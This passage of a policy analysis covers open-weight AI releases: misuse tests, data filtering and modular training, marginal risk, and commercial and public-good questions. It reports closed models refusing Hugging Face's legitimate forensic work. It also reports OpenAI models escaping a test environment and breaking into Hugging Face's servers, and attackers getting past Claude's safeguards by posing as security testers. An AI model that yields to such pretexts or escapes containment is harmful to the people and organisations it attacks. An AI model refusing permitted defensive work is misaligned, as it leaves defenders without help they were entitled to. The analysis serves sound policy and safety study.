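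The altered model did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields. The difference was small on at least one biology test. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on troubleshooting and "tacit knowledge", the practical skill scientists pick up in a laboratory. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

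OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could already do in biology, but not enough to justify withholding it. Hundreds of altered copies followed, which suggests OpenAI was right to assume that the model's refusals would not last.

This is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3, and an attacker might well prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody monitors. The comparison with other open-weight models is fairer, since their users aren't monitored either.

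The test also measured only what OpenAI could get the model to do in 2025. Anyone with a copy of the weights can combine them with better software and training methods years later. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

OpenAI also chose its own standard for deciding whether to publish. Özcan and colleagues criticise the lack of outside oversight and add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

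### Can a developer leave the dangerous knowledge out?

A model that never learned how to do something harmful may be safer to publish than one that has learned to refuse. An attacker can undo the refusals with a little training, but has to get missing knowledge from another source.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data stripped of text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A quick first step flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a second program judged which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

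The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. Models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training, withstood less than a tenth as much. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

The filter also removed many harmless documents, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find, and it may barely hinder an attacker who already has the right documents.

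It is also unclear how well the results carry over to larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a more capable model may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains. Casper and colleagues report in their survey that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They can't say exactly why the results differ, because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power that took. Casper and O'Brien worked on both the survey and the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, and to their credit they included a result unfavourable to their own method.

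Anthropic and AE Studio, an American software company that also researches AI safety, have worked on a different approach called modular training. The developer reserves part of the model's weights for dangerous knowledge. During training, text labelled as dangerous changes only that part, while other text trains the rest. The developer can delete the reserved part before publishing the model, or keep a complete version for trusted users.

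Modular training should handle labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled dangerous text also tends to affect that part most. In an Anthropic experiment published in December 2025, researchers removed biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard method of making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. The result is encouraging, but Wikipedia is small and tidy compared with a frontier model's training data. Modular training also gives no protection if a thief takes the complete version.

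Hacking knowledge is harder to remove from a model than biology knowledge, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw needs to know how someone could exploit it. A model without that knowledge would also be worse at defence. Chinese developers are still trying to remove the offensive skills while keeping the defensive ones. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither company appears to have published evidence of how well the reduction withstands fine-tuning.

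The survey by Casper and colleagues lists 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which concern filtering training data. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to last better than filtering out toxic language or a narrow topic. Researchers don't know how to filter reliably across many languages, or how to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability from harmless text. A failed filter can also waste a long training run, because the developer may not discover the failure until the end.

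### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Marginal risk is the harm that a published model adds beyond the harm people could already do with other tools. Even a model with no safeguards adds little danger if everyone already has something equally useful. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a widely used way of assessing marginal risk. The assessor first describes a specific threat, then the existing risk and defences. Next, the assessor asks what the model adds and how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed research on the misuse of open models and found that it was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

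Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into small companies, and 60 succeed with the help of a newly published model. These numbers are invented.

| What the criminals would otherwise use | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools | 20 | 40 |
| A closed model whose host blocks some requests and bans some users | 35 | 25 |
| The best open-weight model already available | 50 | 10 |

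The model adds 40, 25 or 10 successes, depending on the comparison. A developer deciding whether to publish would probably use the comparison in the last row, since criminals can already download the older model. A government planning its defences should care more about the total of 60.

The last row also has a flaw, because it doesn't show how small increases add up across releases. If five developers in turn each publish a model that adds 10 successes, each can truthfully say that its release changed little, although together they have added 50. This is why Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison a moving target.

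The table shows successes per attempt, but a model may do more harm by making attempts cheaper. Suppose the criminals made 1,000 attempts with the older open-weight model, and 50 succeeded. With the new model they can afford 3,000 attempts, and 180 succeed. The success rate rises only from 5 to 6 per cent, but there are 130 more victims.

Defenders can also use the new model to find and fix flaws. If this lowers the success rate to 1.5 per cent, 45 of the 3,000 attempts succeed, five fewer than before the model came out. An assessor who tests only how much the model helps attackers would miss this effect.

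### What did a DeepSeek model add to Vapor Panda's attacks?

In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

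Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a free program intended for authorised security testing. ARTEX connects to a separate AI model and gives it tools for running commands, a shared record of what it has found, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks. The group ran it mostly on a DeepSeek model, along with a second model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important points.

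CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised. That figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack had succeeded.

AI mainly added speed and scale. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, said that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A program may waste many of its commands, however. CrowdStrike's report, quoted in the National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, concludes that one operator could probably try more techniques on more targets at once than by working manually.

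The techniques were familiar. In an attack on a Greek government body, for instance, the operator gave the program a copy of a mail server's directory from 2022. The copy contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and the program used them to read people's email. A skilled person could have done the same. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers said that organisations with round-the-clock monitoring could still detect and stop such attacks.

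It is less clear what the publication of DeepSeek's weights added. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so the attackers could have used its service without downloading anything. Korea JoongAng Daily reports only that the group may have run models itself to save money. A single intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost about $4,200 at the $3 per million that Moonshot charges for fresh input to K3. A group attacking hundreds of targets therefore has good reason to look for something cheaper.

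The public reports don't establish whether Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own service or ran the weights on its own machines. The case is evidence against publishing the weights if the group ran them itself, but mainly evidence of weak safeguards at a host if it used the service.

According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the FBI found that DeepSeek's smaller Flash models were the most popular choice on the ARTEX installations it analysed. The FBI attributed this to their ability, their low price and the lack of visible safeguards when an attacker describes the work as a security test. It did not list openness as a reason, though openness may help explain the price, since other companies can offer the same model.

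ARTEX's developer withdrew the program from GitHub in October after reports of abuse, but people kept sharing copies and a commercial version. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November. This free program may matter as much to attackers as any particular model, because they can connect it to whichever model they prefer.

### Attackers also use closed models

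ARTEX can connect to Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Attackers often combine open and closed models. In September and October 2026, an attacker CrowdStrike believes is a Chinese-speaking criminal broke into South Korean financial companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker used DeepSeek, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and asked Claude to help find places to sell the stolen data.

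Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude in cyberattacks on about 30 targets in 2025. The group told Claude that it worked for a security company testing defences, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. Claude's safeguards failed, but Anthropic could see the activity on its own service and disrupt the campaign.

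| Campaign | Models used | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored group, 2025 | Claude (closed) | About 30 targets |
| South Korean financial companies, September–October 2026 | DeepSeek and GLM (open-weight), Grok and Claude (closed) | Data on about 67,000 people stolen |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek (open-weight) and an unidentified model | More than 200 organisations targeted |

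The campaigns in the table took place up to a year apart. In that time, models and the software around them improved a great deal, and security companies learned what to look for. The table therefore doesn't show that open-weight models cause larger attacks.

The most capable open-weight model is not necessarily the most useful one to attackers. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research company, had recorded no attacks involving Kimi K3 and thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. Tse and colleagues likewise expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse the largest models. This is somewhat reassuring about K3 today, but smaller models keep improving.

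TeamT5 also found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. Some of that increase could have other causes, such as new orders from the government.

Attacks run by AI do not always succeed. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker who used DeepSeek to search for weaknesses. The automated attack stalled at the targets' login systems, but the attacker then got into some systems manually, using information the AI had gathered. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about the operation because the AI had accidentally exposed the attacker's files.

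CrowdStrike learned about the South Korean attacker's methods in a similar way, from files left open on a server. The public record may therefore overrepresent careless attackers. A disciplined group that runs a model on private machines would be much harder to find, and such a group also gains the most from having the weights.

The clearest case of harm from published weights is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Being able to run the models privately matters here because a host could block such requests and report the user. The harm is already widespread and does not require a frontier model.

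### GLM-5.2 and the break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an AI system broke into the company's servers through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. The company first noticed the attack with the help of language models that sort through security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

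Investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine. They wanted AI to reconstruct what the attacker had done, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. When they submitted the attacker's commands to closed models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says such an analysis would usually take days.

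Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable. It also reports that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, which Hugging Face did not yet know when it published its account. An open-weight model helped investigate this attack by closed models.

Running GLM-5.2 locally also let Hugging Face avoid sending the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials in it, to another company. This benefit would remain even if closed models stopped refusing such work. Many organisations have legal or commercial reasons to keep evidence of a break-in on their own machines.

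The refusals are a weaker argument for publication, because hosts can reduce them. A provider could verify a company's security staff in advance and then relax the safeguards for its account. Anthropic already offers Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. But a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait days for approval, and a small business may never qualify. Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model tested and ready before an attack, and says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

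Hugging Face is also unusually well placed to follow its own advice, because it employs AI specialists and has suitable hardware. In the comments below its account, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for organisations without expensive servers. An open-weight model helps a defender only if the defender can run it or find a trustworthy host. Defenders also have to worry about hidden backdoors in models they didn't train.

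The case is one company's account of its own investigation, and it does not directly compare GLM-5.2 with another method. It still shows a real benefit. The attackers in these cases could lie to get around a closed model's safeguards or switch to another model, while an investigator who described the task truthfully was refused.

### Patches take days and vaccines take months or years

When someone finds a flaw in a program, the developer can fix it and send the fix to every user. A model that finds flaws can therefore make everyone safer if defenders use it first. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai did this before publishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026, alerting organisations to weaknesses in their systems. Because open models lag behind closed ones in capability, other defenders have time to do the same with closed models.

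Many people install security fixes late or never, and attackers move quickly. CrowdStrike (2026) examined attacks on flaws with a published working demonstration. In the first half of 2026, 88 per cent of the attacks it observed took place within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports the researchers' view that frontier models are probably increasing the number of flaws defenders must handle.

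Zhang points out that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to guard against all of them. An attacker can also tolerate many failed attempts, but a defender who lets AI change an important system must trust it not to break anything. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

In biology, defenders have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it, which takes longer than sending out a software fix. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. AI may shorten the search for a vaccine, but it can do less to shorten the trials, because researchers have to wait to see whether people who receive the vaccine stay healthy.

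In biology, an attacker who has correct instructions still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can make some of these harder to obtain without controlling AI. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers refuse to make dangerous sequences for unknown customers. This screening helps no matter which model an attacker uses, including one published years ago.

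These obstacles make it hard to interpret biology tests on which models score close to human experts. A model that answers questions about failed experiments may give a beginner help that used to require an experienced colleague, but the beginner may still fail in the laboratory. Zhang reports that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Developers of open-weight models can't restrict them later if the risk turns out to be real, so they should require stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights.

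### The case for publishing and the case for waiting

Supporters of publication can argue that withholding weights hurts honest people most. A spy or criminal who can't download the newest model can use an older one, trick their way past a closed model's safeguards or steal someone's access to it. An investigator or university researcher is more likely to obey the rules and go without the model. Researchers also need weights to study how a model works inside and to test whether its safeguards last. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, was possible only because the researchers could attack the models directly.

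Brookings adds that open systems are a better basis for security because anyone can examine them. That argument is more convincing for ordinary software than for weights, because a programmer can read source code, find a mistake and correct it, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way.

Those who favour waiting can point out that a developer can still publish weights it has withheld, but can't take back weights it has published. Waiting also gives defenders time to use the model first. They may not need the weights for this, because a host can give them supervised access.

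For a model about as capable as others already available, the argument for publishing the weights seems stronger, since attackers gain little and some defenders gain a tool they can control. The argument for waiting is much stronger when a model would be the first open-weight one able to do something dangerous. The existing evidence is least useful for judging that situation, because most of the recorded attacks used familiar techniques.

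Security companies could provide better evidence by reporting whether attackers ran a model themselves or used someone else's service, at least where they have recovered the configuration files. They could also count attacks that defenders stopped with an open-weight model and could not have stopped as quickly without one. Successful defence rarely makes the news, so a list of published incidents will make attackers look more successful than they are.

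For biology, the most useful evidence would come from trials that give some beginners an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and others only ordinary internet access. Both groups would attempt the same harmless laboratory tasks, chosen to require skills similar to those needed for dangerous work. Researchers would have to repeat the trial as models improved, since a reassuring result for one model would be weak evidence about its successor.

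## In what sense do published weights become a public resource?

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. Street lighting is an example. The files of a published model fit this definition, but the computers that run the model, the services that offer it and the developer's next version do not.

### Which part is a public good?

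Even closed weights meet half of the definition, because one person's use of the files takes nothing from anyone else. Anthropic could hand out a million copies of Claude and still have its own. It can keep people out only because it controls the copies. A developer loses that power once it publishes a model's weights and strangers have saved them.

A licence can still deny some people permission to use the weights. Meta's licence for Llama 4 grants no rights to people or companies based in the EU. A European hospital with a legal department will probably comply, but a student who finds a copy on another site may never see the licence.

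| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep others out? | Public good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | No; a copy takes nothing from the original | Not in practice, once enough people hold copies | Yes |
| Computing power | Yes; a busy chip has less capacity for other work | Yes; the owner decides who uses it | No |
| Hosted service | Yes; more users slow it down unless the host adds chips | Yes; the host can charge, limit or ban users | No |
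| Future versions | No, once they exist | Yes; the developer can keep them | Only if the developer publishes them |

Computing power can run short quickly, as the K3 user with two servers found when the system had to handle 54 requests at once. A free service has the same problem. Public AI, a non-profit that hosts models, offered the Swiss model Apertus to everyone when it came out in September 2025. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) puts the computing power it set aside at more than 115,000 GPU-hours, or about 13 GPUs running day and night for a year. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) also hosts Apertus. Although anyone may download the files that both services run, CSCS (2026) limits its service to its own users and Swiss academics.

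Publishing one model doesn't oblige a developer to publish the next. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages during 2019, then released no other language model's weights until gpt-oss in August 2025. People who had built on GPT-2 had no claim to GPT-3. Other developers may fill the gap. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), a submission to the US government, observed that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. But each time, a developer had to pay for a new model and choose to publish its weights.

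Public goods are hard to fund because people benefit just as much if they contribute nothing, which is why towns pay for street lights out of taxes. A developer that publishes weights can't charge everyone who downloads them, so much of the money for its next model has to come from other sources.

### What the files leave out

Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data and code can run and change the model but can't retrain it from scratch, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. This matters most when a fault comes from the training. A researcher who suspects that a model memorised private documents can test its answers but can't search the text it was trained on. With the data and code, the researcher could at least find the cause, although almost no one could afford to retrain a large model.

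No one is obliged to maintain a published model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer loses control of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, notes that the same loss of control protects users if the developer changes its commercial terms.

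Volunteers can fix some of a model's faults by fine-tuning it, but this works less well than maintaining open-source software. A programmer can correct a few lines of a program and offer the correction to all its users. Fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the model, and merging several people's changes can weaken or undo some of them.

Developers also learn less from downloaded copies, because they don't see where the model fails. The Apertus team has partly remedied this through Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton. Since September 2026, Lumo users have been able to choose Apertus and share their chats anonymously with the researchers, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*.

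The public has no say in what the developer trains next or whether it publishes the result. Most people also lack the hardware to run the largest models they are free to download.

### When a company chooses to publish

Most open-weight models become public because a company decides to release them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta did with Llama. OpenAI can pay for such models with investors' money and income from its closed models, and Meta can use income from its advertising business. Either company can stop publishing when it no longer sees a benefit.

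The company usually decides for itself whether a release is safe. OpenAI described how it had tested gpt-oss, but according to Özcan and colleagues, Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which Meta hadn't committed to do in the framework. They found no common standard for such decisions, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

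Tech Policy Press reports that the US government has started a voluntary safety review for AI models, but the review apparently leaves out open-weight ones. This seems backwards, since a company can't reverse the publication of a model's weights.

### Publishing a model after its successor

A company can also sell access to a model and publish the weights once it has a better one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but nothing obliged xAI to meet that date.

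This route makes the next model easier to fund, because the company has already earned money from the old one and keeps the new one to itself. It also gives the company time to see how people misuse a model before deciding whether to publish it. However, xAI made that decision alone, and its licence forbids using Grok 2.5 to train other foundation models, apart from fine-tuned versions of Grok.

The main drawback is age. Because the capability lag is only a few months, a year-old model will probably offer little that people can't already download, so releasing it adds little danger. The release still helps researchers and anyone who built something on the old model and doesn't want to replace it. A shorter delay would make the release more useful, but also riskier and more costly to the company.

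### The Manhattan Institute's bargain

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposed making such releases regular. Leading AI companies want a "safe harbour" from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

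The schedule would partly solve the problem of future versions. Gupta and his co-authors complain that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan around them. Outside evaluation would also be better than a company judging its own model. The evaluator would need to be independent of the whole industry, since companies that sell closed models benefit from stricter scrutiny of open ones. Axios reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of rules that protect the largest companies from competition.

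The companies would still have to pay for the models, presumably with revenue from their closed ones. The released models would need to be good enough to compete with Chinese open-weight models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. The memo concedes that few models would meet all these conditions. Publishing a model's weights also makes the model easier to distil, so a company would expose one model in return for help protecting its others.

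The proposal also assumes that the companies need the safe harbour, which several antitrust officials doubt. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows some cooperation on safety, and invited the companies to bring him specific concerns. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said more bluntly, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both remarks and says the Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance.

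If the guidance lets companies share information about attacks, they will have much less reason to give away models in return for permission. They might still want protection for agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Mondaq notes that an earlier government statement on sharing cybersecurity information doesn't necessarily cover such agreements. But they are closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, so Congress may be reluctant to allow them even if companies give away models in return.

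### Could a state buy or compel publication?

Governments have bought inventions for the public before. In 1839 the French government bought the details of the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, and published them. In return, it gave lifetime pensions to Louis Daguerre and the son of his late partner. No government appears to have bought and published the weights of a leading AI model.

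If a government bought a model's weights in order to publish them, taxpayers would reward the developer and help it fund the next model. The price would be hard to set, because the developer knows much more than the government about what the model could earn, and the model's value falls quickly. A fair price in January could be far too high by July if an open-weight model had caught up. A government that took a year to negotiate might buy a model no better than one the public could already download. An independent body should decide whether the model is safe to publish before the government pays, because otherwise the government would be judging the safety of a model it had just promised to publish.

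A law could instead require publication. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that leading developers publish much smaller versions of their best models after a set delay. Regulators could enforce this through existing law, such as the US Export Control Reform Act. The paper argues that findings about a small model often apply to a larger one, so outsiders could study safety without the full model.

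The developer would pay for the small model, which should cost little compared with the original. The law would set the size limit and the delay, and both would reduce the danger. But the proposal is mainly for researchers. A small model would give the public only part of the original's ability, and might not show faults that appear in larger models.

Requiring companies to publish their full models would be much harder. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, which the government must pay for if it takes them. An American law of this kind could therefore leave taxpayers paying for the models. It would also discourage investors from funding expensive models. A state that took the weights for its own secret use would avoid some of these problems, but the public would not be able to download them.

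### Apertus and Olmo

Some developers plan from the start to publish nearly everything. Two of the most complete examples are Apertus and the Olmo (also written OLMo) series from the American research institute Ai2.

| | Apertus | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, all Swiss public institutions | Ai2, a non-profit founded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen |
| Funding | Mostly public | Philanthropy, with later support from the US government and NVIDIA |
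| Weights | 8 billion and 70 billion | 7 billion and 32 billion |
| Published besides the weights | Training code, intermediate versions, tests, and scripts for preparing the data | Training code and data, intermediate versions, tests and logs |

The programme behind Apertus started with more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. It also received 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal research institutions that includes both universities, and outside money. The GPU-hours would keep 4,096 GPUs, the most the team used at once for Apertus, busy for about 100 days. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA announced $152 million for Ai2's work on open models.

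This is a lot for academic research, but not enough for a frontier model. K3 has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus. Small models are at least easier for the public to use. At 4 bits per weight, the larger Olmo takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good home graphics card.

The Apertus team trained its model on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English. It also accepted restrictions that a company might have avoided. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even if the text had been collected before the owners asked. The team also used a training method that kept the model from learning long passages word for word.

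Apertus was poorly received, and some early users called it unusable. A year later it had passed four million downloads, but weaknesses on important tasks still held it back, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* By comparison, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

Downloads are a rough measure, since one user can download a model many times. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. One adapted version, from a project in Singapore, works in several South-East Asian languages. In SWI swissinfo.ch's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*, Lavrovsky says Apertus was meant as a base for others to adapt, never as a competitor to ChatGPT. Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds AI products, told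 the site that it uses Apertus because the model is good, not out of charity.

Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can also handle images and sound. The Swiss AI Initiative calls the model competitive with the best open models of the same size on its *Apertus* website. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its 32-billion-weight reasoning model as the strongest fully open one at the time. Neither developer claims to match the best models overall.

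The gap may narrow with Apertus 2.0, which the team expects to release in early 2027. According to Blick, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it will be the largest model the team can train on its own machines. If Switzerland wants a much larger model after that, it will have to buy or rent more chips.

Public funding solves part of the problem that voluntary releases leave open, because Apertus doesn't need to earn money from each version to pay for the next. It still depends on the government continuing to fund it. Like a company, the team makes the first judgement about whether its model is safe to publish, but outsiders can check far more of its work.

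### Who owns it, and who decides?

A model is publicly available if anyone can get it and use it. It is publicly owned if a public body holds the rights to it. It is under democratic control if people can influence what the developer builds and publishes, usually through elected representatives. A model can have any of these features without the others. gpt-oss is available to everyone, but OpenAI's managers decide whether it will have a successor. A government could own a secret military model that its citizens can't use or ask about.

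Apertus comes closest to having all three. Public institutions built it and gave it away under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The ETH Board, whose members the Swiss government appoints, supervises the two universities. Democratic control is still very indirect, since Swiss voters don't choose the training data or the release date. The team published the charter of values it used for handling controversial subjects, so anyone can criticise it, but the team decides whether to change it.

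Public ownership of the model doesn't extend to every service that uses it. Current AI, a non-profit that supports AI in the public interest, built a chatbot on Apertus. Petersen writes in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that EPFL neither operates the chatbot nor manages its users' data. A user who objects to how the chatbot works has to complain to Current AI.

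Companies that support open weights often have in mind private control by the customer. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let organisations control their data, avoid depending on one supplier and own the value they create with AI. These benefits are real, but they go to whoever has the skill and hardware to use the weights. A bank that adapts an open-weight model can keep the improved version to itself.

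A leak makes a model available without giving the public any ownership or control. After the LLaMA leak, anyone could get the weights, but Meta kept whatever legal rights it had and owed the new users nothing. Those users had no training data, no promise of corrections and no claim to Llama 2. One person with a copy had decided for everyone to make the model public, without having to consult anybody or answer for the consequences.

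## Who gains and who loses commercially when weights are public?

When a company publishes a model's weights, customers usually gain, because many hosting companies can sell the same model and have to compete on price. The hosts get a product they didn't pay to develop, and chip makers sell them the hardware to run it. The developer gives up much of what it could have earned as the model's only seller, so it needs another way to profit from the release. Companies that sell similar models can also lose income, even if they haven't published any weights.

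### How publication pushes the price down

Once a model's weights are public, a host that charges far more than its costs will lose customers to one that charges less. According to the Manhattan Institute's memo, this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The hosts didn't pay to train the model, so they can profit at prices too low for the developer to recover its training costs.

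Suppose a company spends $300 million training a model, and any host can run it for $2 per million tokens. All figures in this example are invented and cover one year of sales. If the company keeps the weights, it sells 60 trillion tokens at $10 per million. If it publishes them without conditions, the price falls to $2.50 and total use doubles to 120 trillion tokens, of which the company sells a quarter. If the weights leak instead, large hosts avoid them for legal reasons, and the company loses only a tenth of its sales to people who run the model themselves.

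| | Closed sale | Open publication | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2.50 | $10 |
| Tokens the developer sells | 60 trillion | 30 trillion | 54 trillion |
| Developer's revenue | $600 million | $75 million | $540 million |
| Developer's running costs | $120 million | $60 million | $108 million |
| Training cost | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Developer's profit or loss | $180 million profit | $285 million loss | $132 million profit |

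After publication, customers buy twice as many tokens and pay $300 million instead of $600 million. The other hosts share $45 million after running costs. The developer is worse off unless it earns at least $465 million from the release in some other way.

The leak does much less damage because the law still deters most commercial hosts. If courts decided that copyright doesn't cover weights, and the files had spread too widely to remain a trade secret, ordinary hosts might start selling the leaked model. The developer's results would then be closer to those in the middle column, but without the goodwill a company gets from choosing to publish.

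### Why companies publish anyway

Nvidia has the simplest reason to release open models. It sells the chips that most hosts need, and a good free model gives people a reason to buy or rent more of them. According to TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Hugging Face report, Nvidia and its competitor AMD have released more new open models in 2026 than any other American companies. Nvidia uses its Nemotron models partly to show what its chips can do.

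Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and also rents out servers. It offers Qwen through its cloud service to businesses in South-East Asia and Africa, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google*. A business that starts with a free Qwen model may later pay Alibaba to run it.

Meta earns its money from advertising. In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. A free Llama also made it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge high prices, and reduced the risk that Meta would come to depend on a competitor's model.

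OpenAI sells models, so it has more to lose from publishing weights than a company that doesn't. It published gpt-oss but kept its stronger models closed, so it probably lost few sales. The release gave developers an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, and many downloaded it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that six months after release, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age.

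Chinese developers want customers abroad but are short of chips, partly because of American export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, says publishing a model lets a company use computing capacity other firms have already built. Publishing also helps developers reach customers who don't want to send their data to a Chinese company, since those customers can run the model through an American host or on their own machines.

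Moonshot's original Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later models, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. American companies then built products on those models. Cursor, which makes programming tools, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5.

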